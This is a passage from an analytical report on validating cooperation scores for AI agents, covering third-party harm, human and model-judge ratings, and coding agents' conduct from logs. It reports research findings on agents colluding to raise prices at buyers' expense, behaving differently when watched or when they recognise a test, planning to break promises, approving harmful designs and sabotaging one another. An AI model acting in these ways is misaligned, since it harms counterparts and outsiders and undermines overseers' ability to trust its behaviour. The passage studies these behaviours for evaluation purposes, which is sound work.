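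Counting every loss to outsiders would go too far. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent's order changes a rival's revenue and perhaps the risks that workers face, although neither the rival nor the workers helped authorise it. The workers' risk clearly belongs in the criterion, but including the rival's lost revenue would make competition look harmful. If one of the two sellers cuts its price from 95 to 75, the other loses 105, but the total for everyone rises from 240 to 320. Economists therefore usually leave out losses that result only from a competitor's better offer.

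Net surplus also doesn't always reflect buyers' losses. It falls in the pricing example only because four sales no longer happen. If all ten buyers were willing to pay 100, charging 95 instead of 75 would move 200 from them to the sellers without changing net surplus. Anyone who considers the overcharge a harm has to record the buyers' loss separately.

The agents themselves shouldn't decide what counts as harm. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) leaves that judgement to outsiders such as the operator of the affected platform. It cites a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without leaving any agent worse off. (Such severe incidents are rare, which makes them hard to predict from a test.)

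It is also unclear how far to follow a deal's consequences. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) studied a game in which three players exchange goods. Even in this tiny market, every trade between two players affects the third, because it changes what the two hold and therefore which trades the third can make. A researcher can only set a cut-off in advance, for example by counting direct losses to identifiable people within 90 days. Researchers should probably measure harm over a whole period of operation instead of a single deal, because agents repeat their mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that misreads one page and places forty bad orders before anyone checks.

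### Harm that several agents cause together

A validation study needs a harm figure for each agent, but several agents may cause one harm jointly. If the study measures how much smaller the harm would have been had one agent behaved differently, it can count the same harm more than once. In the pricing example, if either seller had charged 75, all ten buyers would have bought at 75 and none of the loss of 140 would have occurred. This method therefore attributes 140 to each seller, or 280 in total, twice the actual loss.

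The same method can attribute too little harm to each agent. Anthropic had a group of agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. The agents flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 of 2.4 million. If one agent had held back, the others would probably have jammed the system anyway, so the method would attribute almost none of the harm to any single agent.

Splitting the harm equally avoids both errors and is reasonable if the agents played similar parts, but the agents in Lee's mixed markets played different ones. Gemini sellers always opened at 3.00 and tended to settle at high prices, while DeepSeek sellers charged slightly less and took more of the sales. When two of each shared a market, the Gemini sellers had an average price of 1.85 and a collusion index of 0.59, compared with 1.79 and 0.87 for the DeepSeek sellers. Which sellers get the blame therefore depends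 on whether it goes to those who keep prices up (Gemini) or those who profit (DeepSeek).

Replacing some of the agents in a group is more informative. The buyers' index was 0.76 with four DeepSeek sellers and fell to 0.32 when two of them were replaced with Gemini. Lee's comparisons of this kind are only suggestive, because none of the effects of mixing models on the collusion index remains significant after correction for the number of tests. But the approach is practical in simulations, where a researcher can put each agent into many groups in place of a standard model and average the change in harm. Real markets rarely allow this, and the average still depends on which groups the researcher chooses.

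### Starting with a short list

Despite these difficulties, researchers can already choose a few specific harms and count them. Lee counted the buyers' losses. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured harm in two software tasks. In one, the agents built a system to recommend the news articles that would attract the most views, in a dataset where false stories tended to attract more. The harm was the percentage of recommended articles that contained misinformation. In the other, the agents wrote a policy for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, and the harm was the percentage of sepsis cases missed.

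With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goal but worse at avoiding harm. On scales from 0 to 1, they scored 0.087 higher for views and 0.142 lower for avoiding misinformation. On the sepsis task, they scored 0.163 higher for cost and 0.154 lower for catching cases. With the newer Opus 4.5, the sepsis gap almost disappeared but the misinformation gap did not change, and Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for GPT models. In one run, an agent proposed a method that maximised misinformation. Its teammate had designed a more balanced one but approved the proposal without objecting. A measure of agreement within the team would have scored this as smooth cooperation.

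Shen and colleagues took the scenarios for ten further tasks from large enforcement actions by US federal agencies. This is a sensible way to choose them, because somebody has already judged the conduct harmful enough to punish. But Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of cases also reflects the agencies' powers, resources and politics.

A count of harms needs an accompanying measure of benefit, because an agent that refuses every job harms nobody. How to weight the two is a separate decision. It also helps to measure both what agents say and what they do. *Colosseum* (2026) uses a model to rate agents' messages for collusion, and calculates how much an alliance gains from its members' actions. The second measure could reveal collusion between agents that never discuss it.

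Any list will leave out harms that nobody expected and small losses spread over many people. It may also miss harm that involves no coordination. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research in which a shopping platform and its sellers independently learn strategies that exploit the biases of customers' agents. The customers lose even though the platform and sellers made no agreement. If developers train agents against the list, the remaining harm may shift towards whatever the list omits.

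### When a better score predicts more harm

Suppose a researcher accurately scores agents by their cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent then sells in the two-seller market alongside a copy of itself, and each copy charges 95 with a probability equal to the score. With a score of 50%, the sellers earn a joint profit of 165 and the buyers gain 135, on average. With a score of 100%, the sellers earn 210 and the buyers gain 30.

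In this market, every increase of 60 in the sellers' joint profit reduces net surplus, the total for everyone, by 80. The test's validity coefficient for net surplus is therefore the negative of its coefficient for joint profit, so if one is .60, the other is −.60. Choosing agents for their high scores would make the buyers worse off, even though the test measures cooperation correctly.

Cooperation can also protect outsiders. When Anthropic's agents fought over the program, their sabotage would have harmed anyone who relied on it, so in a real company more cooperative agents would have spared outsiders a loss. Researchers who pooled both kinds of situation might find a coefficient near zero and wrongly conclude that the score is unrelated to third-party harm. They should therefore calculate a separate coefficient and a separate score for each agent in each kind of situation. In a test with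 equal numbers of both, an agent that always cooperates with teammates and never with competing sellers would have an overall cooperation rate of 50%, about the same as an agent that chose every move at random.

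## The case for asking people to rate cooperativeness

Asking people to rate an agent they have dealt with can reveal problems that nobody thought to put on a list of harms. Suppose a seller's agent tells the buyer not to worry about packaging, then charges extra for it because the contract doesn't mention it. The log shows a completed deal with no broken terms, but the buyer would say that the agent went back on an understanding. An agent can also be rude, or answer so grudgingly that the other side stops asking, without affecting the price.

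Supervisors' ratings are the usual criterion in personnel research. Few jobs produce anything as easy to count as sales, and even when sales can be counted, a supervisor can allow for a salesperson's poor territory. Someone rating a selling agent could similarly allow for a stubborn buyer. In principle, then, ratings can be both less deficient and less contaminated than records.

### Who does the rating

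The agent's principal, its counterpart and an outside observer may rate the same deal very differently. In Deal A, where the buyer pays 115 for fast delivery, the seller gains 45 and would probably be delighted with its agent. The buyer might be content until it learned that others charge 100. An observer who read the messages might care most that the seller's agent avoided a question about rivals.

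Principals know best what they wanted, but they usually see only the result of a negotiation. Watching it may not help, because an agent's behaviour can change when its user is present, as *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) found. Principals' ratings also mostly reflect how well the agent served them. If the agent lied to get a better price, they might rate it higher.

The counterpart is in the best position to judge courtesy and good faith. But the counterpart also benefits when an agent gives away its principal's money, so the customers who talked Claudius into discounts might have rated it very highly. And if the counterpart is an AI agent, the person behind it may never have seen the conversation.

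Outside observers have no stake in the deal and can compare many agents, but a transcript can mislead them. In 160 simulated negotiations between AI agents, *Mind or Message?* (2026) found that the agents agreed 96.2% of the time and that the transcripts read like competent bargaining. But only 0.7% of the agreements were Pareto efficient, and the average deal lost 20.5% of the available joint value. On one issue both sides wanted the same thing, but they failed to settle on it in 76.6% of deals. Overall, the agents lost only 3.7 percentage points less than the average package that both sides would have accepted. An observer who didn't know what each side wanted could hardly have noticed these losses.

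### Choosing the questions

The best-known questionnaire for negotiators is the Subjective Value Inventory, which Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006) introduced in *What Do People Value When They Negotiate?* It has 16 questions, four on each of these subjects:

- the terms, such as whether the person is satisfied with them or feels that they lost
- the self, such as whether the person lost face or acted against their principles
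- the process, such as whether the counterpart listened and whether the talks were fair
- the relationship, such as whether the person trusts the counterpart

The questions about process and relationship are the most useful for rating an agent's cooperativeness. Someone may like the terms because they bargained well against an uncooperative agent, so an average of all 16 answers would be partly contaminated. (Researchers also use the inventory to predict whether people will want to deal with each other again.)

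*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) develops a scale specifically for AI partners. The scale began with eight characteristics of a good partner in joint work, such as making its intentions clear, being reliable and responding to guidance. The final version has 14 statements, all beginning "I had the feeling that", which people rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree).

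In one of their studies, 94 students played Hanabi, a card game in which partners build sequences of cards together. Players can see their partner's cards but not their own, and can communicate only through a limited number of hints. On average, the students rated human partners 4.1, a program that followed rules taken from human play 3.7, and a program that had learned the game by playing with the rule-based one 2.4. Programs trained with a single partner often play badly with anyone else, so the scale seems to distinguish good partners from bad ones.

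It is less clear that the scale measures willingness to cooperate. Across the studies, its scores correlated more strongly with ratings of the partner's competence (.74 on average) than with ratings of the partner's warmth (.57). A well-meaning but clumsy agent could therefore get a low rating. Attig and colleagues say that researchers still need to link the ratings to objective results, such as task performance and error rates.

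### Halo, leniency and labels

Halo is the tendency to let a general impression influence every specific rating. Edward Thorndike described it in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), after finding that army officers' ratings of quite different qualities in their men were too closely correlated. Attig and colleagues' scale may have the same problem. Its statements cover eight characteristics but statistically behaved like measures of one thing, so people who found a partner reliable also tended to find it communicative and open to guidance. This could be because good partners really do have all eight characteristics, or because people formed one impression and answered every question from it. Both explanations predict the scale's high internal consistency (.93 out of a possible 1), so that figure can't show which is right.

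The result of a task can create a halo effect too. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), players who won a game with an AI teammate rated their trust in it 3.36 on average, compared with 2.44 for players who lost or drew. The study had only 21 games, and the AI may have played better in the games it won. But if players give an agent credit for a lucky win, luck distorts their ratings as well as the result.

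Leniency means rating everyone too generously. It affects a validity coefficient only if some agents happen to get more generous raters than others, or if nearly everyone gets top marks. People seem to be especially lenient towards themselves. In the Hanabi study, the students rated their own contribution to the team at 4.5 with a human partner, 4.7 with the rule-based program and 4.6 with the learned one, so their self-ratings hardly changed even when they thought the partner was terrible. Principals might be similarly lenient towards agents they chose and instructed.

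What raters already know about an agent may also influence their ratings. SIOP reports that supervisors' ratings of an employee depend heavily on how much they like the employee, what they expect, and whether the two share an ethnicity. For AI agents, a model's name or price could create such expectations. Seeing the agent's published cooperation score before rating it would be worse, as it is when a supervisor knows an employee's test score.

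In the Hanabi study, Attig and colleagues told the students whether each partner was human or artificial after the games but before the questionnaire. The small difference in ratings between the human partners and the rule-based program (4.1 against 3.7) could therefore be partly a reaction to the label, but the label can't explain the large difference between the two programs, since both were labelled artificial. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding what the partner is until people have finished rating it. They can account for differences in leniency by having each person rate several agents and comparing each rating with that person's own average.

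### How far raters agree

Even trained supervisors often disagree about the same worker. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative Analysis of the Reliability of Job Performance Ratings*, combined many studies and found an average correlation of about .52 between two supervisors' ratings of overall performance. If the disagreement is all random error, a single supervisor's rating has a reliability of .52. The average of k raters is more reliable:

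reliability of the average = k × .52 / (1 + (k − 1) × .52)

This gives .68 for two raters and .81 for four. An employee rarely has four supervisors who know their work well, but thousands of people may deal with copies of the same AI agent. A researcher could therefore easily collect enough ratings to make random error negligible.

Personnel psychologists often have only one rating per worker, so many use the attenuation formula to correct for its low reliability. If the reliability is .52, an observed coefficient of .30 becomes .30/√.52, or .42. LeBreton, Scherer and James (2015), in *Corrections for Criterion Reliability in Validity Generalization*, objected that such corrections make selection tests look better than they are. Earlier research suggested that a single test could explain at most about 16% of the variance in job performance, but later studies reported up to 36%. LeBreton and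 colleagues attribute much of this increase to lower standards for reliability, not to better tests.

They showed the problem by applying the correction to several tests at once. For example, suppose four unrelated tests each correlate .35 with supervisors' ratings. Together they explain 4 × .35², or 49%, of the variance in the ratings. Dividing by the reliability of .52 raises this to 94%, which would mean that four tests can predict almost everything about how well people do their jobs. That is hard to believe, and the most likely explanation is that .52 is too low.

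Murphy and DeShon argued in 2000 that the correlation between raters doesn't estimate reliability. Two supervisors may disagree without either being wrong, because they saw different parts of the job, and they may agree only because they share a prejudice. Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones replied in *Reliability Is Not Validity and Validity Is Not Reliability* (2000). They regard a shared prejudice as a problem of validity, which a reliability coefficient isn't meant to detect.

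Both halves of Murphy and DeShon's argument apply to AI agents. Suppose that 35% of the variance in ratings comes from how cooperative the agents are, 17% from a liking for fluent writing that all raters share, and 48% from differences between raters. Two raters' scores would then correlate .52. But even the average of a million raters would correlate only √(.35/.52), or .82, with cooperativeness, because averaging doesn't remove the shared liking. Raters can also disagree without being wrong, because two people who rate the same agent have usually had different conversations with it. If the agent treats firm negotiators well and takes advantage of timid ones, their ratings should differ, and averaging them would hide the difference in treatment that a researcher wants to find.

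### What people noticed in Project Deal

Project Deal, which Anthropic ran among 69 of its employees in December 2025, is the most realistic test so far of whether people can tell how well an agent served them. Each person got a budget of $100, and Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then listed goods, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting anyone. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. In the market whose deals people later carried out, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

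Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Afterwards, Anthropic showed people their results from all four versions and surveyed them before revealing which version was real.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
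|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Satisfaction with deals (scale of 1 to 7) | 0.22 higher, not statistically significant |
| Fairness of deals (scale of 1 to 7) | 4.05 for Opus, 4.06 for Haiku |
| Preferred version, among people who had each model once | 17 chose Opus, 11 chose Haiku |

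The price differences are substantial, given that the median item cost $12. In an extreme case, a seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the selling agent and $38 when Haiku was.

The fairness ratings give little support to Anthropic's conclusion that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. The scale ran from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other, with 4 meaning fair to both. Anthropic doesn't specify which party was at which end. If 1 meant unfair to the seller and 7 unfair to the buyer, someone whose weak agent sold a bike too cheaply and paid too much for a lamp might rate the deals 2 and 6. Their average would be 4, the same as that of someone who considered both deals fair. The problem would be smaller if 1 always meant unfair to the person answering, because both deals would then get a low rating. Measuring how far each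 rating is from 4 would keep opposite ratings from cancelling out, as would asking separately how fair the deal was to each side.

The satisfaction scale doesn't have this flaw, and it showed no significant difference either. But Anthropic's figures imply a 95% interval for the difference of about −0.3 to 0.7 points, so Opus users may have been noticeably happier. The preferences are just as uncertain. Even if 70% of people in general would prefer their Opus results, a sample of 28 would show a statistically significant majority only about half the time. So it is safer to say that people didn't reliably notice the difference than that they didn't notice it at all.

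People may also have had good reasons to prefer their Haiku results. For example, someone might reasonably value getting the lamp they wanted from Haiku over getting a better price on something dull from Opus. In that case, prices would miss something that the person's preference captured. Still, these people could compare four sets of results side by side, while ordinary customers would see only one and find a bad deal much harder to recognise. Customers may also judge fairness by what they are used to paying, so those whose weak agents regularly overpaid might come to consider the high prices fair.

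### People who play with AI partners

Games with a clear score make it easier to see when people's ratings differ from results. In Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, 29 people played with two programs without knowing which was which. One followed hand-written rules, and the other had learned the game by a method designed to help it work with unfamiliar partners. Team scores didn't differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based partner. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, players found the learned partner unpredictable and untrustworthy, and disliked it even when the team did well.

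The same group later tested eight programs with 241 people (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*). This time people gave the two original programs comparable teamwork ratings, so the earlier preference may not be robust. Some other learned programs were among the highest rated, so people don't dislike learned partners in general.

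The larger study also comes close to validating a cooperation score against human ratings. Each program had a score for how well it played with a range of unrelated programs, and the researchers correlated these scores with people's ratings of the programs' teamwork.

| Predictor of people's teamwork ratings | All eight programs | Without the random player |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with other programs | .37 | .05 |
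| Score of the human and program together | .35 | .20 |

The first coefficient is respectable, but it falls when a program that chose its moves at random is removed. Almost any measure can distinguish such a program from a competent one, so a company choosing between serious candidates would need the second column. However, these correlations use individual ratings, so disagreement between people lowers them. The programs' average ratings could be more predictable, although seven programs are too few to say much.

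The coefficients may be low partly because people react strongly to visible blunders. Players could press a button whenever they found their partner's move questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the program played a card, the information available to the program showed that the card was unplayable. The two programs that played best with other programs made this mistake relatively often, and people rated them poorly.

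Hanabi partners share the same goal, so ratings from that game are little use for measuring selfishness. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) used a game in which two players collect coloured coins. A player gains one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is in the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. They trained some agents with rewards for only their own points and others with rewards for both players' points. They also made half of the agents clumsy by replacing half of their moves with random ones.

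People rated the generous agents as much warmer and the steady ones as more competent, so the halo effect didn't stop them from telling the two qualities apart. They preferred both generous agents to both selfish ones. Of the selfish agents, they preferred the clumsy one, presumably because it was worse at taking their coins. A criterion based on counterparts' ratings could therefore penalise competence that a criterion based on task success would reward.

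Ratings of warmth and competence predicted people's stated preferences better than the points alone did. To test whether this also held for people's actions, McKee and colleagues had 301 other people play one round with an agent and then choose whether to play the next round with it or alone. People's impressions again predicted their choices better than the points did. The choice is itself a useful criterion, because it affected what people earned and didn't require them to interpret a scale.

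Scores and ratings sometimes agree. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports a study with 119 participants in which one agent achieved higher team scores than both alternatives, and people also rated it above one of them for trust and fluency. A researcher who wants good results and satisfied users has to measure both scores and ratings.

### Language models as raters

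Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask a language model to read the transcript and rate the agent instead. *CollabBench* (2026) does this for agents that share household tasks with a partner. The questions include whether the agent followed requests, kept its partner informed and showed encouragement or politeness. The benchmark checks the model's ratings by measuring their rank correlation with people's ratings, across five types of player and five tasks.

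Such a check is necessary, but a judge can agree with people without being accurate. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. It also found that GPT-4 tended to favour longer answers, and that the order of the answers could change which one it chose. If people are also biased toward long, fluent messages, a judge with the same bias will agree with them more often. A model judge does have one advantage over an observer who reads a transcript without knowing what each side wanted. Researchers can give it both sides' private values for every negotiation, and it can check them without fatigue.

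A model judge may favor agents related to it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models tended to rate their own text above other text that people considered equally good. Suppose six agents are equally cooperative, but three come from the judge's model family. The judge rates those three 5 and the others 4. Suppose also that the cooperation score came from games played with a partner from that family. Those three coordinate with the partner more easily and score 80%, while the others score 60%. The validity coefficient is then a perfect 1, even though the agents don't differ in cooperativeness.

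Researchers can reduce this contamination by using judges from several developers and leaving out each judge's ratings of related models. Adding copies of one judge won't help. Their ratings will agree far more closely than two supervisors' ratings do, and anyone who treats that agreement as reliability will wrongly conclude that the ratings are nearly perfect.

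## The case for judging conduct instead of results

A rater who calls an agent cooperative may be reacting to its fluent writing or to a lucky result. A researcher can avoid some of these errors by counting particular acts in the agent's log, such as lies and broken promises. By this standard, a cooperation score is good if it predicts the agent's conduct, regardless of the results.

Personnel psychologists have a well-known argument for judging conduct instead of results. *What Is Job Performance?* quotes John Campbell and three colleagues, who wrote in 1993 that performance "is not the consequence or result of action, it is the action itself". Results also depend on luck and on other people. Sonnentag, Volmer and Spychala note in *Job Performance* that even an excellent car seller sells little when demand is low. Similarly, an agent that bargains honestly and patiently may produce no joint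 surplus because its counterpart walks away for no good reason.

*The Modeling and Assessment of Work Performance* (Campbell and Wiernik, 2015) counts a result as performance only if the worker controls it almost completely. Working code might qualify when an agent programs alone, but a signed contract wouldn't, because the counterpart also has to sign.

Their definition counts only actions that contribute to the organisation's goals as performance, so someone still has to decide which actions those are. That decision is harder for cooperation, because the two sides of a deal may want different conduct. A buyer would like the seller's agent to match every concession, while the seller might prefer it to match very few.

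### Coding conduct from a log

Researchers can find evidence of most of the relevant conduct in an agent's messages and actions. They should measure each kind of conduct relative to the number of opportunities for it, because an agent that never promises anything can't break a promise.

| Conduct | Count it as a share of |
|---|---|
| Promises kept | promises that came due |
| Relevant facts disclosed | facts that the agent knew and ought to have disclosed |
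| False statements | factual claims that a coder can check |
| Threats | messages sent |
| Concessions returned | concessions that the counterpart made |
| Help given when asked | reasonable requests that the agent could meet |

Opportunities to break a promise are easy to count in a game. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), agents publicly announced their moves before making them. The payoffs were fixed, so the researchers could list every combination of announcements, find every such opportunity, and check who would benefit from breaking the promise. In a real negotiation, a coder has to find the opportunities by following a written rule.

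*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) offers a useful model for such a rule. A statement counts as a commitment if it is public and specific enough for a partner to rely on, even if the partner never formally accepted it. The agent abandons the commitment if it later acts in a materially different way without first publicly revising its plan. For example, an agent says it will take 4 units of silicon and no fibre, its partner plans around this, and the agent then takes 6 units of fibre as well.

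Under this rule, an agent can escape any commitment by announcing a change of plan at the last minute. That may be acceptable when agents are only coordinating their plans, but not when a buyer has paid for delivery on Tuesday. A stricter rule would require consent from whoever received the promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that language models often misjudge whether they have been released from a promise. Larger models, and those that reason at length, dropped promises when anyone told them to, while smaller ones kept promises even after the other party had released them.

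*Empty Commitments* (2026) studies agents that make promises their set-up prevents them from keeping, such as promising to do something after they have stopped running. The counterpart is let down whether the agent couldn't keep its promise or made it in bad faith, but a developer would fix the two problems differently.

Rules for two of the six kinds of conduct could read as follows.

- Promises kept: count a promise whenever the agent tells its counterpart that it will do something specific by a stated time. If the counterpart agrees beforehand to a new time, use that one, and if it releases the agent altogether, leave the promise out. Code the promise as kept if the agent does what it said in time, and otherwise as broken. Note whether the agent was ever able to keep it.
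- Help given when asked: count a request whenever the counterpart asks for something specific that the agent can supply at no material cost to its principal. Leave out requests for confidential information. Code the help as given if it arrives in time to be useful, and otherwise as withheld.

The table applies both rules to the seller's agent in a possible log of Deal B (the standard delivery at a price of 80).

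| Log | Code |
|---|---|
| The buyer's agent asks for the seller's lowest acceptable price. The seller's agent declines to give it. | Not counted, because the figure is confidential |
| The agents agree on 80. The seller's agent promises to ship on Tuesday and to send a tracking number on the day it ships. | Two promises |
| The buyer's agent asks for the parcel's dimensions so that it can reserve storage. The seller's agent looks them up and sends them. | Help given |
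| On Monday, the seller's agent reports that the carrier has cancelled and asks to ship on Thursday. The buyer's agent agrees. | New date for shipping |
| The seller's agent ships on Thursday but sends no tracking number. | One promise kept, one broken |
| On Friday, the buyer's agent asks for the number, which is in the seller's records. It gets no reply. | Help withheld |

The seller's agent kept one of its two promises and met one of two requests. But if the parcel arrives safely, the deal produces a joint surplus of 40, split equally, and probably leads to no dispute, so most outcome criteria would show no problem. The missing number lowers both rates, so researchers should decide in advance whether one lapse may count twice.

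The codes don't show whether the agent intended to keep its promises. *When Agents Lie* (2026) adds a private planning stage to repeated games, so researchers can identify promises that an agent planned to break when it made them. Companies may not have access to this planning when the agent belongs to someone else.

Coders also have to agree with each other. Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, had a language model label agents' messages as questions, disagreements, suggestions or acknowledgments, and then had a model from another developer label them again. The two models agreed 94% of the time on whether a passage contained a disagreement. But disagreements were rare, so two coders who mostly answered "no" would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

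κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For disagreements, κ was .69, which implies that the models would agree about 81% of the time by chance. For acknowledgments, the models agreed only 90% of the time, but κ was higher, at .81. Threats and lies will probably also be rare in most logs, so researchers should report κ for them as well as raw agreement.

It is also better to treat good and bad conduct as separate outcomes, because an agent that answers every request may still lie about its prices. Campbell and Wiernik report that theft, bullying and similar behaviour at work are not simply the opposite of helpfulness and seem to have different causes.

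### Studying properties of agents

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* makes the related proposal that researchers study specific properties of agents instead of running more prisoner's dilemmas. These properties include whether an agent makes threats, lets others take advantage of it, or keeps commitments even when doing so leaves it worse off.

The foundation's researchers argue that results from simple games are hard to generalise, while in complex games it is hard to tell cooperativeness from reasoning ability. They add that models react to changes in wording that have nothing to do with the payoffs, and have probably seen the classic games in their training data. A model may also cooperate because it is a poor strategist, in which case its cooperation would give false reassurance about later models. Models may also recognise that they are being tested,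 especially when the scenario looks nothing like their usual work.

A single property is easier to test in many settings, some of which a model may not recognise as tests. Researchers can also separate what an agent can do from what it tends to do, for example by distinguishing an agent that can deceive but rarely does from one that can't. A later version of the proposal, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, adds properties that appear only in relation to other agents, so testing an agent alone may not be enough.

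The proposal favours measuring conduct, but uses results to find out which conduct matters. It needs evidence of how far an agent has a property and of how that property affects the outcomes of the agent's interactions. As evidence of such an effect, the researchers cite a finding that agents used a common resource more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did. The researchers don't claim that any property on their list is desirable in itself, since this depends on the agent's other properties and where it works. They would also keep using simulated games to check whether the properties predict outcomes.

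### Good teamwork and poor results

Task success can hide poor teamwork. *Collab-Overcooked* (2025) is a cooking benchmark in which two agents have different abilities, so neither can finish a dish alone. *Beyond Task Success* (ICML 2026) added kitchens in which either agent could do the whole job. It found that teams with high success rates often repeated work and answered requests late or not at all. Results also depended heavily on which model took which role. Prompting the agents to think about each other's beliefs improved some measures but didn't reliably solve these problems.

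Wasted work and ignored requests are clearly faults, but some other measures of teamwork are harder to interpret. *Who Is Helping Whom?* measured how much people and agents relied on each other's actions in a similar cooking game, and found consistently low reliance even in pairings that earned high rewards. Low reliance would be a problem if the agents were ignoring useful help, but it might be a sensible division of labour if the partners could cook just as fast separately.

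*COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) tested the relationship between process and results more directly. In one of its two environments, agents collected resources and made tools. To collect valuable resources, several agents had to have the right tools, stand close enough and act at the same moment. The researchers recorded how far each attempt fell short of these requirements. The table gives average results for teams of six agents using GPT-5.4, where a lower shortfall is better.

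| How the agents communicated | Score | Steps completed | Shortfall in position | Shortfall in tools and prerequisites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 691 | 68 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Through a leader | 230 | 46 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Discussion in a fixed order | 35 | 21 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The teams that best met the requirements of joint work achieved the least. Discussion used up their limited time, but they also scored less per step. Yang and colleagues observed that agents tended to follow whoever spoke first and were less likely to move on to more valuable resources. The shortfalls cover only resources that the agents tried to collect, so a team can also keep them small by attempting nothing difficult. Each average comes from only five runs, and the scores varied widely. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, teams of six scored higher with a leader than without messages (142 compared with 87),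 so communication does not always lower scores.

Measures like these are still useful for finding out what went wrong. Yang and colleagues built a system that predicts which requirement a team is about to miss and makes the agents discuss it. This improved results but required extra messages and time.

Keluskar and colleagues tested whether changing the agents' manner affected results. They told some agents to be kind and cooperative, and others to have traits such as "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish". Another group got a neutral prompt to be direct, candid and sceptical of consensus. In the coding and research tasks, the main outcome measured was the number of milestones a team completed.

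| Model | Coding: normal | Coding: hostile | Coding: blunt | Research: normal | Research: hostile | Research: blunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.1 | 9.5 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| Grok-3 | 14.2 | 10.9 | 11.9 | 17.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 12.8 |

Keluskar and colleagues conclude that hostility does much less damage in coding, because a program has to satisfy formal rules however the agents talk to each other. But three of the four models still completed 14% to 27% fewer coding milestones when hostile. Only Grok-3's drop was statistically significant, but the coding test used just five tasks, compared with 15 for research, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

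The hostile prompt also told agents to be selfish and uncooperative, so the experiment can't show that rude language alone caused the harm. The blunt prompt produced almost no open disagreement, yet Grok-3 and DeepSeek did much worse at research with it. Prompting agents to be kind made no significant difference in either task. A criterion that rewarded a pleasant manner would therefore have poorly predicted how much these teams got done.

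In bargaining, GPT-4o agents reached agreement 37% of the time with the normal prompt, 71% when told to be kind, and 1% when told to be hostile. But the hostile agents still changed their opening offers in 90% of negotiations, compared with 95% for agents with the normal prompt. A researcher who coded only whether agents changed their offers would have rated the hostile ones almost as cooperative as the normal ones.

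### When the criterion resembles the test

Suppose a test counts how often an agent keeps its word in a trading game, and the criterion counts how often it keeps its word in real trades. A high correlation between the two may show that the agent behaves consistently without showing whether its behaviour benefits anyone.

Campbell himself had encouraged researchers to make tests resemble the job. Smith (1991), in *Work Samples as Measures of Performance*, describes a 1968 paper in which Wernimont and Campbell distinguished signs from samples. A sign indicates a disposition, as a personality questionnaire might, while a sample is an example of the behaviour itself. They preferred samples because they held that past performance is the best predictor of future performance. For an agent that will arrange deliveries, the prisoner's dilemma is closer to a sign, and a simulated delivery contract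 is a sample.

A test can resemble the outcome it predicts too closely. Smith reports figures that Robertson and Kandola collected in 1982 for tests in which people made decisions in job-like situations. The tests' median validity was .28 across 53 coefficients. When the criterion was another set of simulated tasks, in an assessment centre, the median was .75, but across only seven coefficients. Robertson and Kandola warned that such figures could be measures of reliability instead of validity. A correlation between two tests does not show how either relates to the job.

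But consistency can't be taken for granted, even when a test closely resembles the work. Smith describes a study of sewing machine operators whose test tasks were almost identical to parts of their job. Their test times had correlations of −.02, −.06 and −.08 with their piece-rate earnings. (Earnings may have been a poor criterion, so the operators could still have worked in the same way in both settings.)

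The consistency of AI agents is more doubtful, because they may recognise a test or respond to a small change in wording. *M3-BENCH* (2026) compared what agents did, thought and said in 24 games where players' interests partly conflict. The best models could outperform people on the tasks, but people were much more consistent across actions, thoughts and words. Evidence that an agent's promise-keeping in a test predicts its promise-keeping at work would therefore be useful.

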